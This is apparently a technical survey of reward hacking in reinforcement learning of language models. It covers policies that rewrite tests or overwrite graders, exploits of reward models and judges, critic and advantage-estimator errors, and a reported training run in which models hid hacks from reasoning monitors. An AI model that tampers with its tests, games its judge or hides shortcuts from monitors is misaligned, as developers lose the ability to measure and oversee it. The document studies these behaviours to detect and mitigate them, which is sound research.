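A coding policy may be able to change the test itself. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues classify this separately from exploiting a judge's blind spots, because the policy tampers with the system that measures its work.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the tests for programming problems, but did not suggest it. Code that compiled received a reward of 0.5, plus another 3 if it passed every test. From the start, many responses rewrote the tests, but the new tests usually contained checks that the models' own code failed. After about ten updates, the models went back to trying to solve the problems, and rarely succeeded. After about 25 updates, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that always passed. Both models followed this sequence in all five repetitions.

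Hacking returned because the policy earned so little reward from correct solutions. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, one of the models never went back to rewriting tests. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, the lower they set the limit, the sooner hacking returned.

To discourage the hacking, Wu and Tang looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes sentences about taking shortcuts from similar sentences that are not. They then reduced the reward for responses in which this pattern was stronger than the group's average. For one model, the share of hacked responses fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems it really solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Wu and Tang acknowledge that denying the model access to the tests is generally simpler, but they gave it access because this makes hacking easy to recognise and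 study.

A policy can also learn to hack before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies models that can overwrite the program that grades them. Gupta and Joshi report that six models first imitated another model's solutions, 1.2% of which hacked the grader. Two of the six began to hack within 100 updates, and their true reward collapsed. Two of eight models learned to hack without those examples, but their true reward only stopped rising. The examples therefore did little to change how many models hacked, though the damage was worse in the models that had imitated them.

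*Countdown-Code* also measures hacking as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, not of all solutions. Otherwise a model that failed every test would have a hacking rate of zero, although it had shown no resistance to hacking.

### Penalties written during training

Counselling and fiction have no stored answer to check, so developers may still rely on reward models trained on human preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that looks for exploits during training.

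Every five updates, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, their reward scores and whether each scored above or below its group's average. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list of penalties $\mathcal{B}_t$, and the reward becomes

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda_{\text{pen}} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y).$$

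Here $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the penalty weight $\lambda_{\text{pen}}$ is 0.5. A penalty is dropped from the list once no sampled response triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each task and measured quality with a separate benchmark.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Average over steps 150–200 |
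|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, reward kept rising while benchmark scores fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Some habits also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

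Scores with Dynalize also fell slightly after their peak, so the method slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In counselling, the replies improved by far the most in how natural and unrepetitive they were, which is close to what many of the penalties target. The four other aspects of quality improved less.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of responses to the original 30,000 or so. Each new pair contrasted a good response with one that showed a penalised habit. The policy exploited the new reward model as well, mostly through different habits. The same happened with retrained judges, where fixing the known exploits left others to find.

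Dynalize can penalise a habit only after the habit has appeared. It also needs an extra model to judge every response, and a policy might learn to fool that judge too.

### What a critic learns from a flawed verifier

By definition, even a perfectly accurate critic reproduces the verifier's mistakes, so it assigns a high value to any point from which the policy is likely to reach an exploit. Huang and colleagues, Egashira and colleagues, and Wu and Tang all trained without a critic, so their experiments could not measure this effect.

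Suppose a judge always accepts a certain stock phrase, and the policy otherwise solves 20% of problems. Once the policy writes the first word of the phrase, it completes it 90% of the time. The value after that word is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92$. If 5% of responses start with that word, the value at the prompt is about 0.24.

At lambda = 0, the word's advantage is $0.92 - 0.24 = 0.68$ in every response that starts with it, including those the judge later rejects. At lambda = 1, the advantage is 0.76 when the judge accepts the response and −0.24 when it doesn't, which also averages 0.68. An accurate critic therefore doesn't raise the word's average advantage. But bootstrapping makes that advantage less noisy, which could help the policy learn the exploit from fewer examples.

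The critic can do more harm if developers repair the judge during training. Until the critic has learned from the new verdicts, it still predicts 0.92 after the first word, so at lambda = 0 the policy keeps getting credit for starting a phrase that the judge now rejects. At lambda = 1, the advantage of a response with the phrase becomes negative as soon as the judge changes. A method like Dynalize, which changes the reward repeatedly, would cause this delay each time if it used a bootstrapping critic. Baldo and colleagues avoid the delay by comparing each response with its group's average.

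## Do critic errors add to reward errors or hide them?

A critic error adds to a reward error when both push the policy towards the same behaviour, and hides it when they push in opposite directions. The hiding is usually temporary, because a critic that keeps learning comes to predict the reward model's scores, including its mistakes. There is little direct evidence on how the two errors interact, since most studies of reward errors either train without a critic or don't check the critic.

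Whether critic errors add to reward errors or hide them matters only when critic errors affect the average update. In PPO, this requires lambda below 1, so the calculations below assume a bootstrapping critic unless otherwise noted.

### The update as a sum of three parts

A bootstrapping critic adds a bias $b_t$ to the average advantage of token $t$, and the policy follows the gradient of the measured reward plus the effect of this bias. Splitting the measured reward $R$ into the intended reward $R^*$ and the difference $R - R^*$ gives the average update

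$$u \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R^*\, g_t\Big]}_{u^*:\ \text{intended gradient}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (R - R^*)\, g_t\Big]}_{u_R:\ \text{reward error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t b_t\, g_t\Big]}_{u_C:\ \text{critic error}}.$$

As before, $g_t$ is the direction that makes token $t$ more likely. The squared length of the total error is

$$\|u_R + u_C\|^2 = \|u_R\|^2 + \|u_C\|^2 + 2\, u_R \cdot u_C.$$

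Whether critic errors add to reward errors or hide them depends on how the two are correlated. If they are positively correlated, they reinforce each other. If they are uncorrelated, two errors of equal size make a total about 1.4 times as large as either. If they are negatively correlated, they partly cancel, but a critic error that is too large can more than offset the reward error and leave the policy worse off than the reward error alone would.

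Suppose the first word of a response decides whether the answer will be plain or padded with filler. Plain answers are truly worth 0.6 and padded ones 0.5. The reward model scores plain answers correctly but gives padded ones 0.7. If the policy pads with probability $p$, the push towards padding is

$$p(1-p)\,(S_{\text{padded}} - S_{\text{plain}}),$$

where $S$ is the score that training effectively uses for each kind of answer. At lambda = 0, this is the critic's prediction after the first word.

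| Score used | Plain | Padded | Preference for padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Reward model, accurate critic | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Reward model, critic bias of +0.1 towards padding | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Reward model, critic bias of −0.2 against padding | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

A critic bias of +0.1 doubles the false preference. A bias of −0.2 reverses it, and the policy learns exactly what people wanted because the two errors happen to cancel. Any bias between 0 and −0.4 brings the preference closer to the intended one. Below −0.4, the preference is further from the intended one than it would be with the reward model's error alone.

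Suppose a reward model overrates padded answers and scores them 0.7. A critic copied from that reward model is accurate if it also predicts 0.7, because a critic is trained to predict the reward the model will give. The critic adds to the reward error only if it overrates padding even more than the reward model does.

### How long a hidden error stays hidden

The reward model is normally frozen, so its preference for padding lasts for the whole run. The critic trains on every new batch, so its bias fades. Suppose the critic's bias starts at −0.2 and halves with each update. The net preference for padding is then −0.1, 0, +0.05 and +0.075 over the first four updates, and it approaches +0.1. If $p(1-p)$ stays roughly constant, the policy returns to its initial rate of padding during the fourth update and pads more from then on.

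A real critic may take longer to correct this kind of bias, because the policy affects which data the critic is trained on. If the critic overrates padding, the policy pads more, and the critic soon has many padded answers to learn from. Underrating padding makes the policy pad less, so the critic has fewer padded answers to learn from and corrects the error more slowly. An error that hides a reward error should therefore tend to last longer than one that adds to it.

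This could mislead developers who are testing improvements to the critic. If the old critic's bias had been hiding a flaw in the reward model, a more accurate critic would lead to more padding and worse answers. The new critic would appear to have caused the reward hacking, when it had only removed a bias that had limited the hacking. With a frozen critic, like the one that caused the collapse on number puzzles described earlier, neither kind of error shrinks on its own.

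### Inflated values and behaviour-supported training

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest argument that the errors build on each other. A reward model has to extrapolate when it scores responses unlike its training data. If those scores are too high, the critic learns inflated values, the policy moves towards more such responses, and the reward model has to extrapolate more often.

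To detect unfamiliar responses, Dai and colleagues trained each reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its training data. A token counts as supported if the model gives it a probability above 0.0001, and a response counts as supported if all its tokens are. The researchers labelled the training data with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO.

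The share of unsupported responses grew during training. When the reward model compared a supported response with the starting policy's response to the same prompt, it agreed with the gold model 76% of the time. For unsupported responses, agreement was 58%, where 50% is chance. In two repeats, agreement was 72% for supported responses and 62% for unsupported ones, and 75% and 59%.

These figures show that the reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text. The critic may add an error of its own, or its inflated values may be accurate predictions of inflated scores. None of the experiments compares the critic's predictions with sampled continuations, so the critic's own error remains unknown.

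The proposed remedy, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), deliberately gives the critic an error that opposes the reward model's. When a token is supported, the critic trains on its usual target for the text that follows. When a token is unsupported, the target becomes a fixed low number, −15 in the main experiments:

$$\text{target for } V(s_{t+1}) = \begin{cases} r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+2}) & \text{if } \beta(a_t \mid s_t) > 0.0001, \\ -15 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

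Here $\beta$ is the predicted probability of the token in the reward model's training data. The low value lowers the token's advantage, and bootstrapping passes part of the penalty back to earlier tokens that tend to lead there.

By the bias formula, this works only if the critic bootstraps. At lambda = 0.95, a value that is 15 too low at one position lowers the advantage of the token that led to it by about 0.75. At lambda = 1, the critic is only a baseline and the average penalty is zero.

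Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the penalty doesn't change the ranking of policies that use only supported tokens. Training then improves the policy until it is the best of these. The policy can therefore move far from its starting point as long as it stays within text covered by the reward model's training data, whereas a KL penalty discourages all movement.

In the experiments, gold reward kept rising with BSPO for reward models of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, while ordinary PPO overoptimised. BSPO also kept the number of unsupported tokens low. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, ordinary PPO's policy won 51% of comparisons with the starting policy after 79 steps and 47% after 158. BSPO's policy won 58% and 62% at the same steps.

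BSPO depends on unfamiliar text being a good sign of reward error, but a reward model can also be wrong about familiar text. If the reward model's training data contain many padded answers that raters liked, BSPO treats padding as fully supported and doesn't correct the model's false preference for it.

### Reward errors that help

A critic error can improve on the measured reward by cancelling a mistake in it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove the stronger result that a wrong reward can sometimes lead the policy to the best response faster than the true reward would.

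Their analysis covers one prompt, a fixed list of possible responses and exact gradients, with no critic. In the simplest case, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(R(y) - \bar R\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $\bar R$ is the policy's average reward. A common response that is fairly good can therefore grow faster than a rare one that is excellent.

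One simulation has a best response with a reward of 1, a mediocre one with a reward of 0.8 and several bad ones with a reward of −1. Suppose the policy starts with a probability of 0.01 for the best response, 0.2 for the mediocre one and 0.79 for the bad ones combined. These probabilities are invented for illustration. The average reward is then −0.62. The best response's logit grows at a rate of $0.01 \times 1.62 = 0.016$ and the mediocre one's at $0.2 \times 1.42 = 0.284$, more than 17 times as fast. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time. Learning then nearly stops, because the best response is too rare to have much effect on the gradient.

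If the reward model instead wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.98, and only the best response's logit grows. Shang and colleagues prove that this mistake can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best response is rare enough at the start.

The example also shows a limit of the three-part formula. The overlap between an error and the intended gradient describes the next update, but it can be a poor guide to the whole run. For a small step, the gain in intended reward is proportional to $u^* \cdot u$. This product falls from 0.171 with the true reward to 0.004 with the wrong one, so the error removes about 98% of the immediate gain. Yet the policy reaches the best response much sooner with the wrong reward.

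Shang and colleagues also identify errors that hardly matter. Overrating a bad response is usually harmless if its score is still below the policy's average, because training still makes the response less likely. Errors on very rare responses also have little effect, at least for a limited time. But a bad response with a middling score can slow learning even if the score is too low to cause outright reward hacking.

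A bootstrapping critic changes the advantage in the same place as the reward does, so a critic that underrates mediocre answers could have the same benefit. Nobody appears to have tested this. The critic's error would have to last long enough for the best response to become common. The best and mediocre responses would also have to be different enough, because when they are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other.

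The theory gave some practical guidance in larger models. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two formatting rules at once. When they gave half the reward for satisfying one rule, the model could end up satisfying only the easier one. When they rewarded it only for satisfying both, it could learn both, if it sometimes satisfied both at the start.

Predicting which reward model would train the best policy proved harder. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models against 13 reward models, using a method without a critic. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore mistakes that are harmless according to the theory. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than the original did, but its correlations with that gain stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

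### When an error flips the sign of the advantage

An error in the size of an advantage makes the policy learn too quickly or too slowly from a response. An error in its sign makes the policy more likely to write something it should avoid. In the padding example, if the policy pads half the time, the average measured reward is 0.65. Padded answers then get an advantage of +0.05 and plain ones −0.05, instead of the intended −0.05 and +0.05. A reward error on one kind of answer reverses the sign for both. A critic bias of −0.2 on padded answers restores both signs.

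Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured these sign reversals without a learned critic, using Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They took the correct signs from a gold reward model. As training went on, a growing share of the advantages had the wrong sign. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50% as the policy moved away from its starting point.

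Their remedy, SignCert-PO, asks how much the reward model would have to change before a response's advantage changed sign. A reward model usually turns a response into a list of features $h$ and computes a weighted sum of them. The advantage is then $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $w$ holds the weights and $\bar h$ is the group's average features. Changing the weights by a distance $\tau$ changes the advantage by at most $\tau\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$, so the sign is safe up to the distance

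$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\varepsilon$ sets how much change to guard against. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, a response with $\Delta_j = 0.5$ keeps 90% of its advantage and one with $\Delta_j = 0.1$ keeps half. If $\Delta_j$ is below 0.05, the advantage changes sign.

The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to one written by a person. The policies had between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

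| Task and policy | Before training (%) | Dr.GRPO (%) | BSPO (%) | SignCert-PO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

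SignCert-PO beat Dr.GRPO in five of the six settings. The margin was wide with the weakest policy and narrow with the 3-billion-parameter policy on summaries. SignCert-PO still needs the KL penalty, since both methods collapsed when the penalty was very small. Ono and colleagues also tuned every method by gold win rate, which developers without a gold model can't do.

The results for BSPO are less encouraging than those Dai and colleagues reported. BSPO had the best score in one setting, but on summaries it did much worse than Dr.GRPO with the two larger policies, and on instructions it finished below the untrained policy. Its last four results come from single runs, but a penalty for unfamiliar text evidently doesn't help everywhere.

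The safe distance $\Delta_j$ measures how sensitive a sign is to the reward model's weights, but an insensitive sign can still be wrong. If the features represent padding as helpful detail, every nearby set of weights may favour padding. In practice, the signs for responses with a larger $\Delta_j$ agreed with the gold model more often, so the measure is informative, though it doesn't guarantee that a sign matches human preferences.

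A learned critic can also reverse the signs of advantages. At lambda = 1, its reversals cancel out of the average update, apart from the effects of clipping. The reversals in Dr.GRPO came from the reward model and didn't cancel.

### Why a well-fitted critic can accompany reward hacking

A critic's value loss (the average of $(\hat V - R)^2$) and its explained variance both measure how well the critic fits the measured reward, so neither can reveal a flaw in that reward. In the padding example, a critic that predicts 0.6 for plain answers and 0.7 for padded ones has zero value loss and an explained variance of 1, while the policy learns to pad.

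The critic's value loss and explained variance can both improve as the policy learns to hack. Suppose a policy solves half of its problems, and its responses give no sign of which ones. The critic can do no better than predict 0.5 every time, which gives a value loss of 0.25 and an explained variance of 0. The policy then finds a phrase that the judge always accepts and uses it in 90% of its responses, all of which are wrong. The critic learns to predict 1 after the phrase and 0.5 otherwise.

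| | Before the exploit | After the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Measured reward | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Value loss | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Explained variance | 0 | 0.47 |

All the numbers developers normally see have improved. The exploit makes the reward easier to predict, so the critic looks better. The value loss might jump briefly when the policy first finds the phrase, because rewards suddenly exceed predictions, but a real improvement in the policy would cause the same jump.

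### A training signal that hid shortcuts

A small training run at Google shows how an added training signal can hide a fault from the people watching for it. The run, which was not part of any production model, put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The case is only an analogy, because the signal did not come from a critic. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage about the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

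Over the run, features that indicate hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone monitoring the reasoning for such terms would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A count of suspicious words would then have exaggerated the improvement even for the hacks the model still discussed. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training signal, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the direct pressure caused the decline in mentions.

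Hacking increased while the evidence of it in the reasoning declined. A critic biased against padding would reduce padding itself for a time. In both cases the fault in the reward remains, but a developer who watches only what the added signal suppresses will think the fault is gone.

### Measuring the two errors separately

Developers can't tell from the quality of the final policy whether to fix errors in the reward model or in the critic. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, make this point about reward learning and policy optimisation in general. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO. Reward models with similar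 accuracy could lead to quite different policies. The lower figure for PPO might partly reflect critic error, but Wen and colleagues attribute it to best-of-n being a more stable method that changes the policy less.

A more direct test needs two comparisons at the same points in training. Take half-written responses from the current policy, let the policy finish each one many times, and score every ending with both the reward model and an independent judge. Then calculate

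$$\text{critic error} = \hat V(s) - \text{average } R, \qquad \text{reward error} = \text{average } (R - \text{judge's score}).$$

With a critic bias of −0.2 on the padded answers, the critic predicts 0.5, while the reward model gives the endings 0.7 and the judge gives them 0.5. Comparing the critic directly with the judge would show no error. Comparing the critic with the reward model shows a critic error of −0.2, and comparing the reward model with the judge shows a reward error of +0.2.

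These errors have to be compared between alternatives, such as endings sampled after a plain opening and after a padded one. An overall average isn't enough, because an error that is the same for every possible token doesn't affect the policy. The critic's share of the difference also has to be weighted by how much of it enters the advantage estimate at the chosen lambda.

The judge is the weakest part of the test, because if it shares the reward model's mistakes, the test will underestimate the reward error. Training several reward models on the same data doesn't provide an independent judge. Dai and colleagues combined four reward models that differed only in their random seed, and this didn't reliably prevent overoptimisation. Human raters or an exact checker would be better, and they need to score only a sample of the endings.

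To find out whether the errors add up over a whole run, researchers could train four policies. Two would use the proxy reward and two the gold reward, and in each pair one would use a learned critic and the other values estimated from sampled endings. With $J$ for the final gold score, the interaction is

$$I = J_{\text{proxy, critic}} - J_{\text{proxy, sampled}} - J_{\text{gold, critic}} + J_{\text{gold, sampled}}.$$

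Suppose the policy with the gold reward and sampled values scores 60, the proxy reward alone lowers this to 50, and the critic alone lowers it to 55. If the errors add up, the policy with both should score 45. If it scores 40 instead, $I = 40 - 45 = -5$, and the errors make each other worse. If it scores 52, $I = +7$, and one error partly hides the other.

The methods needed to test this already exist. Wen and colleagues trained policies on both proxy and gold rewards, and VinePPO replaced the critic with value estimates from sampled completions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This might also help separate a critic's influence from the reward's.

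Very few studies seem to measure critic errors and reward errors in the same run. The direct checks of critics all used math problems with automatically checked answers, where there is little reward error to find. Shang and colleagues and Ono and colleagues studied reward errors without a critic, and Dai and colleagues had a critic but didn't check it against sampled endings. So it is still unknown how often critics add to reward errors in practice, and how often they hide them.

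## Does training without a critic change which errors get exploited?

Removing the critic stops its errors from affecting the policy, but the reward model's errors all remain. Some critic-free methods also add a distortion. GRPO, for example, can make a trivial difference in reward count as much as the difference between solving a task and failing it. The closest evidence to a direct comparison is one pair of training runs on the same flawed reward. Both policies failed in the same way, but the one trained without a critic's baseline failed sooner.

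### What disappears with the critic

A bootstrapping critic can pull the policy towards text that the critic overrates. Training without a critic removes this risk, so the collapse in response length that Yuan and colleagues traced to a badly initialised critic could not have happened under GRPO. Removing the critic changes less at lambda = 1, because there the critic is only a baseline and its errors already cancel out of the average update.

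A valid baseline doesn't change the average update, so subtracting it doesn't cancel the reward model's errors. For a given policy, the average pull towards those errors is the same whether the baseline comes from a critic or from other responses. Anything the method does after subtracting the baseline can change this pull.

### How the critic-free estimators differ

Suppose the policy generates $G$ responses to a prompt, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The leave-one-out method (RLOO) subtracts the average of the other rewards from each reward. Dr. GRPO subtracts $\bar r$ from each reward, and GRPO does the same and then divides by $\sigma$.

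*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods that use statistics from the whole batch of prompts. The basic version usually samples one response per prompt, subtracts the batch average $m$ and divides by the batch standard deviation $s$. The version "with baseline" subtracts the group average first, then divides by the standard deviation $s'$ of the results across the batch.

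The table applies these formulas to a batch of two groups with four responses each. The rewards are 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 in the close group, and 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 in the spread group. The last two columns give the advantage of the best response in each group, leaving out any KL penalty.

| Method | Advantage | Close group | Spread group |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | $r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$ | 0.013 | 0.533 |
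| Dr. GRPO | $r_i - \bar r$ | 0.010 | 0.400 |
| GRPO | $(r_i - \bar r)/\sigma$ | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| REINFORCE++ | $(r_i - m)/s$ | 0.49 | 1.34 |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | $(r_i - \bar r)/s'$ | 0.05 | 2.00 |

The best response beats its group's average by 0.01 in the close group and by 0.4 in the spread group, yet GRPO gives both the same advantage. If the 0.01 comes only from the reward model scoring a confident tone higher, GRPO reinforces that tone as strongly as a large real improvement. Dr. GRPO and RLOO keep the 40-to-1 ratio between the two advantages. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that these two methods differ only by a constant factor.

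Basic REINFORCE++ has a different weakness. Even the worst response in the close group gets an advantage of 0.40, because its reward is above the batch average. The error cancels out on average, like any baseline error, but adds noise.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which changes how much each prompt counts. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Group Policy Gradient* that as the group grows, GRPO's update approaches the true gradient of the measured reward divided by the reward's standard deviation. For a single prompt, this points in the same direction as the true gradient. In small groups the direction can be slightly off because each reward affects both the numerator and the denominator, and Hu and colleagues prove that this makes the estimate biased.

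The effect is easiest to calculate for a verifier that accepts a share $p$ of the responses to a problem. If $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average directions that make accepted and rejected responses more likely, the updates are

$$\text{Dr. GRPO: } p(1-p)\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-), \qquad \text{GRPO: } \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-).$$

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives the same pair of weights for RLOO and GRPO. Under Dr. GRPO, a problem where the verifier accepts one response in 16 counts 23% as much as a problem where it accepts half. Under GRPO, it counts 48% as much. GRPO's extra weight helps if the accepted answer is right. But on a problem the policy can hardly solve, a rare accepted answer is more likely to be a false acceptance, so GRPO should give exploits on such problems more relative weight than Dr. GRPO does.

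The division also weakens the KL penalty, the usual protection against hacking. Lambert notes that PPO traditionally subtracts this penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it separately to the loss. GRPO therefore divides the reward by $\sigma$ but not the penalty. For one prompt, maximising $R/\sigma - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ is the same as maximising $R - \beta\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}$. Relative to the reward, the penalty has 28% of its nominal strength in the spread group and less than 1% in the close group, where the reward is the weakest evidence of quality.

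### When the spread in rewards is mostly error

Whether dividing by the standard deviation helps depends on what causes the differences in reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives the usual argument for the division, which is that it evens out advantages across prompts and so stabilises training. But *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's update for a prompt has a lower limit that grows as the reward variance shrinks, and that doubles if the variance halves and nothing else changes.

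Experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) fit both views. With a learned reward model, whose scores are continuous and noisy, removing the division improved both quality and diversity. With sparse and accurate rewards, removing it made little difference. A consistent bias in the reward model, such as higher scores for confident prose, should do more harm than this kind of noise, because random errors partly average out over many prompts while the bias shifts training in the same direction each time.

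Rewards of 0 and 1 limit how much GRPO can magnify differences in reward. Wei and colleagues calculate that groups of up to 16 with mixed outcomes have a standard deviation of at least 0.24, so the magnification is at most about fourfold. Continuous rewards have no such limit. Early in training on one of their control tasks, Pendulum with 25 actions, group standard deviations near the top of the range were 22 times those near the bottom. By the end, they were 657 times as large. This was the only control task in which GRPO's average score differed from Dr. GRPO's by more than 0.003.

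Small bonuses become dangerous under GRPO when every attempt at a task fails, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four responses get 0 for the task, but one earns a bonus of 0.01. That response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if it had been the only one to succeed. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tested this with language-model agents that earned extra rewards for predictions during long tasks they rarely completed. Changing only that division turned training from catastrophic to harmless.

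Rewarding only improvements in prediction accuracy did not prevent the collapse. This kind of reward works against padding because the differences between successive scores add up to a limited total, but that limit no longer holds once the algorithm rescales the reward at each step.

Dividing by the standard deviation can change where training ends if the reward depends on the whole group, as a bonus for diverse answers does. In one such case, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates that the division moves the end point by up to 0.19 on a probability scale. Policies with 9 billion parameters ended training within 0.01 of the predicted point.

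### Why GRPO can favour long wrong answers

The original GRPO also divides each response's summed token loss by the response's length, so each token contributes less to the update in a longer response. Dr. GRPO removes this divisor too.

Unlike a baseline, the length divisor does not cancel, because the policy controls how much it writes. If the baseline $b$ stays fixed during an update, the policy follows the gradient of

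$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(x,y) - b}{|y|}\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With a baseline of 0.5, a correct answer is in effect worth 0.005 at 100 tokens and 0.0005 at 1,000. A wrong answer is worth −0.005 at 100 tokens and −0.0005 at 1,000. The policy therefore gains by making correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer, even if the verifier never makes a mistake.

Removing the critic does not create this incentive. Hu and colleagues write PPO's loss with the same divisor, and any critic-based system that averages this way has the same incentive. Someone comparing PPO with GRPO can easily attribute an effect of the loss formula to the critic.

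Critic-free methods differ little in measured response length. When Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, responses averaged 860 tokens with GRPO, 866 with RLOO and 832 with REINFORCE++. They also cite DLER, a study in which cutting off long responses reduced accuracy when the algorithm normalised by group but not when it normalised by batch.

### The same flawed reward with two baselines

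The most direct comparison is in *Unlocking the Critic*, where Li and colleagues used a frozen critic as the only reward. The same critic also supplied the baseline in the run that ended with dozens of restated answers per response. They repeated that run with group-relative advantages instead and kept the starting policy, reward, data order and optimiser settings the same.

| | Critic's baseline | Group-relative |
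|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy, AIME 2026 (%) | 29.2 | 28.3 |
| Final accuracy, AIME 2026 (%) | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| Step with the best average over two benchmarks | 110 | 40 |
| Hours to reach it | 16.3 | 5.5 |
| Change in response length (%) | +33.6 | +33.4 |
| Step from which over 90% of responses were cut off | 231 | 150 |

The peaks of 29.2% and 28.3% are practically equal, since they correspond to 70 and 68 correct answers out of 240 (eight attempts at each of 30 problems). Both policies learned to write until they hit the length limit, which suggests that the exploit came from the reward.

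The group-relative policy reached that point faster, but it also improved faster, so it may only have moved more quickly along the same path. Li and colleagues suggest the advantage calculation as another cause. In their account, subtracting the group average doesn't remove the reward's length correction, because the correction differs between responses in a group, and dividing by the standard deviation makes it a larger part of the advantage. But the division scales every term within a group equally, so the length term must gain its extra influence from groups where all the answers are right or all are wrong. In those groups, length accounts for much of the remaining difference in score.

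These are single runs that differ in both the source of the baseline and the normalisation, which used the whole batch in the first run and each group in the second. The reward in both was a frozen critic, so neither policy was free of critic error. Lambda was 1, so neither run used bootstrapping, and the comparison can't show what happens when removing a critic also removes bootstrapping. It is still useful evidence that a group baseline does not protect a policy from a bad reward.

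Other studies swap the estimator but use rewards with no known flaw, so they measure performance and not hacking. Their results also conflict. In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) trained ten policies per configuration on five classic control tasks and found that PPO beat every critic-free baseline except on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. When it could compare 128 simulations at once, Chen and colleagues' group method beat PPO on three of four such tasks and tied on the fourth. The amount of data per update seems to matter a great deal, as in the larger comparison by Wei and colleagues.

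### Hacking several rewards at once

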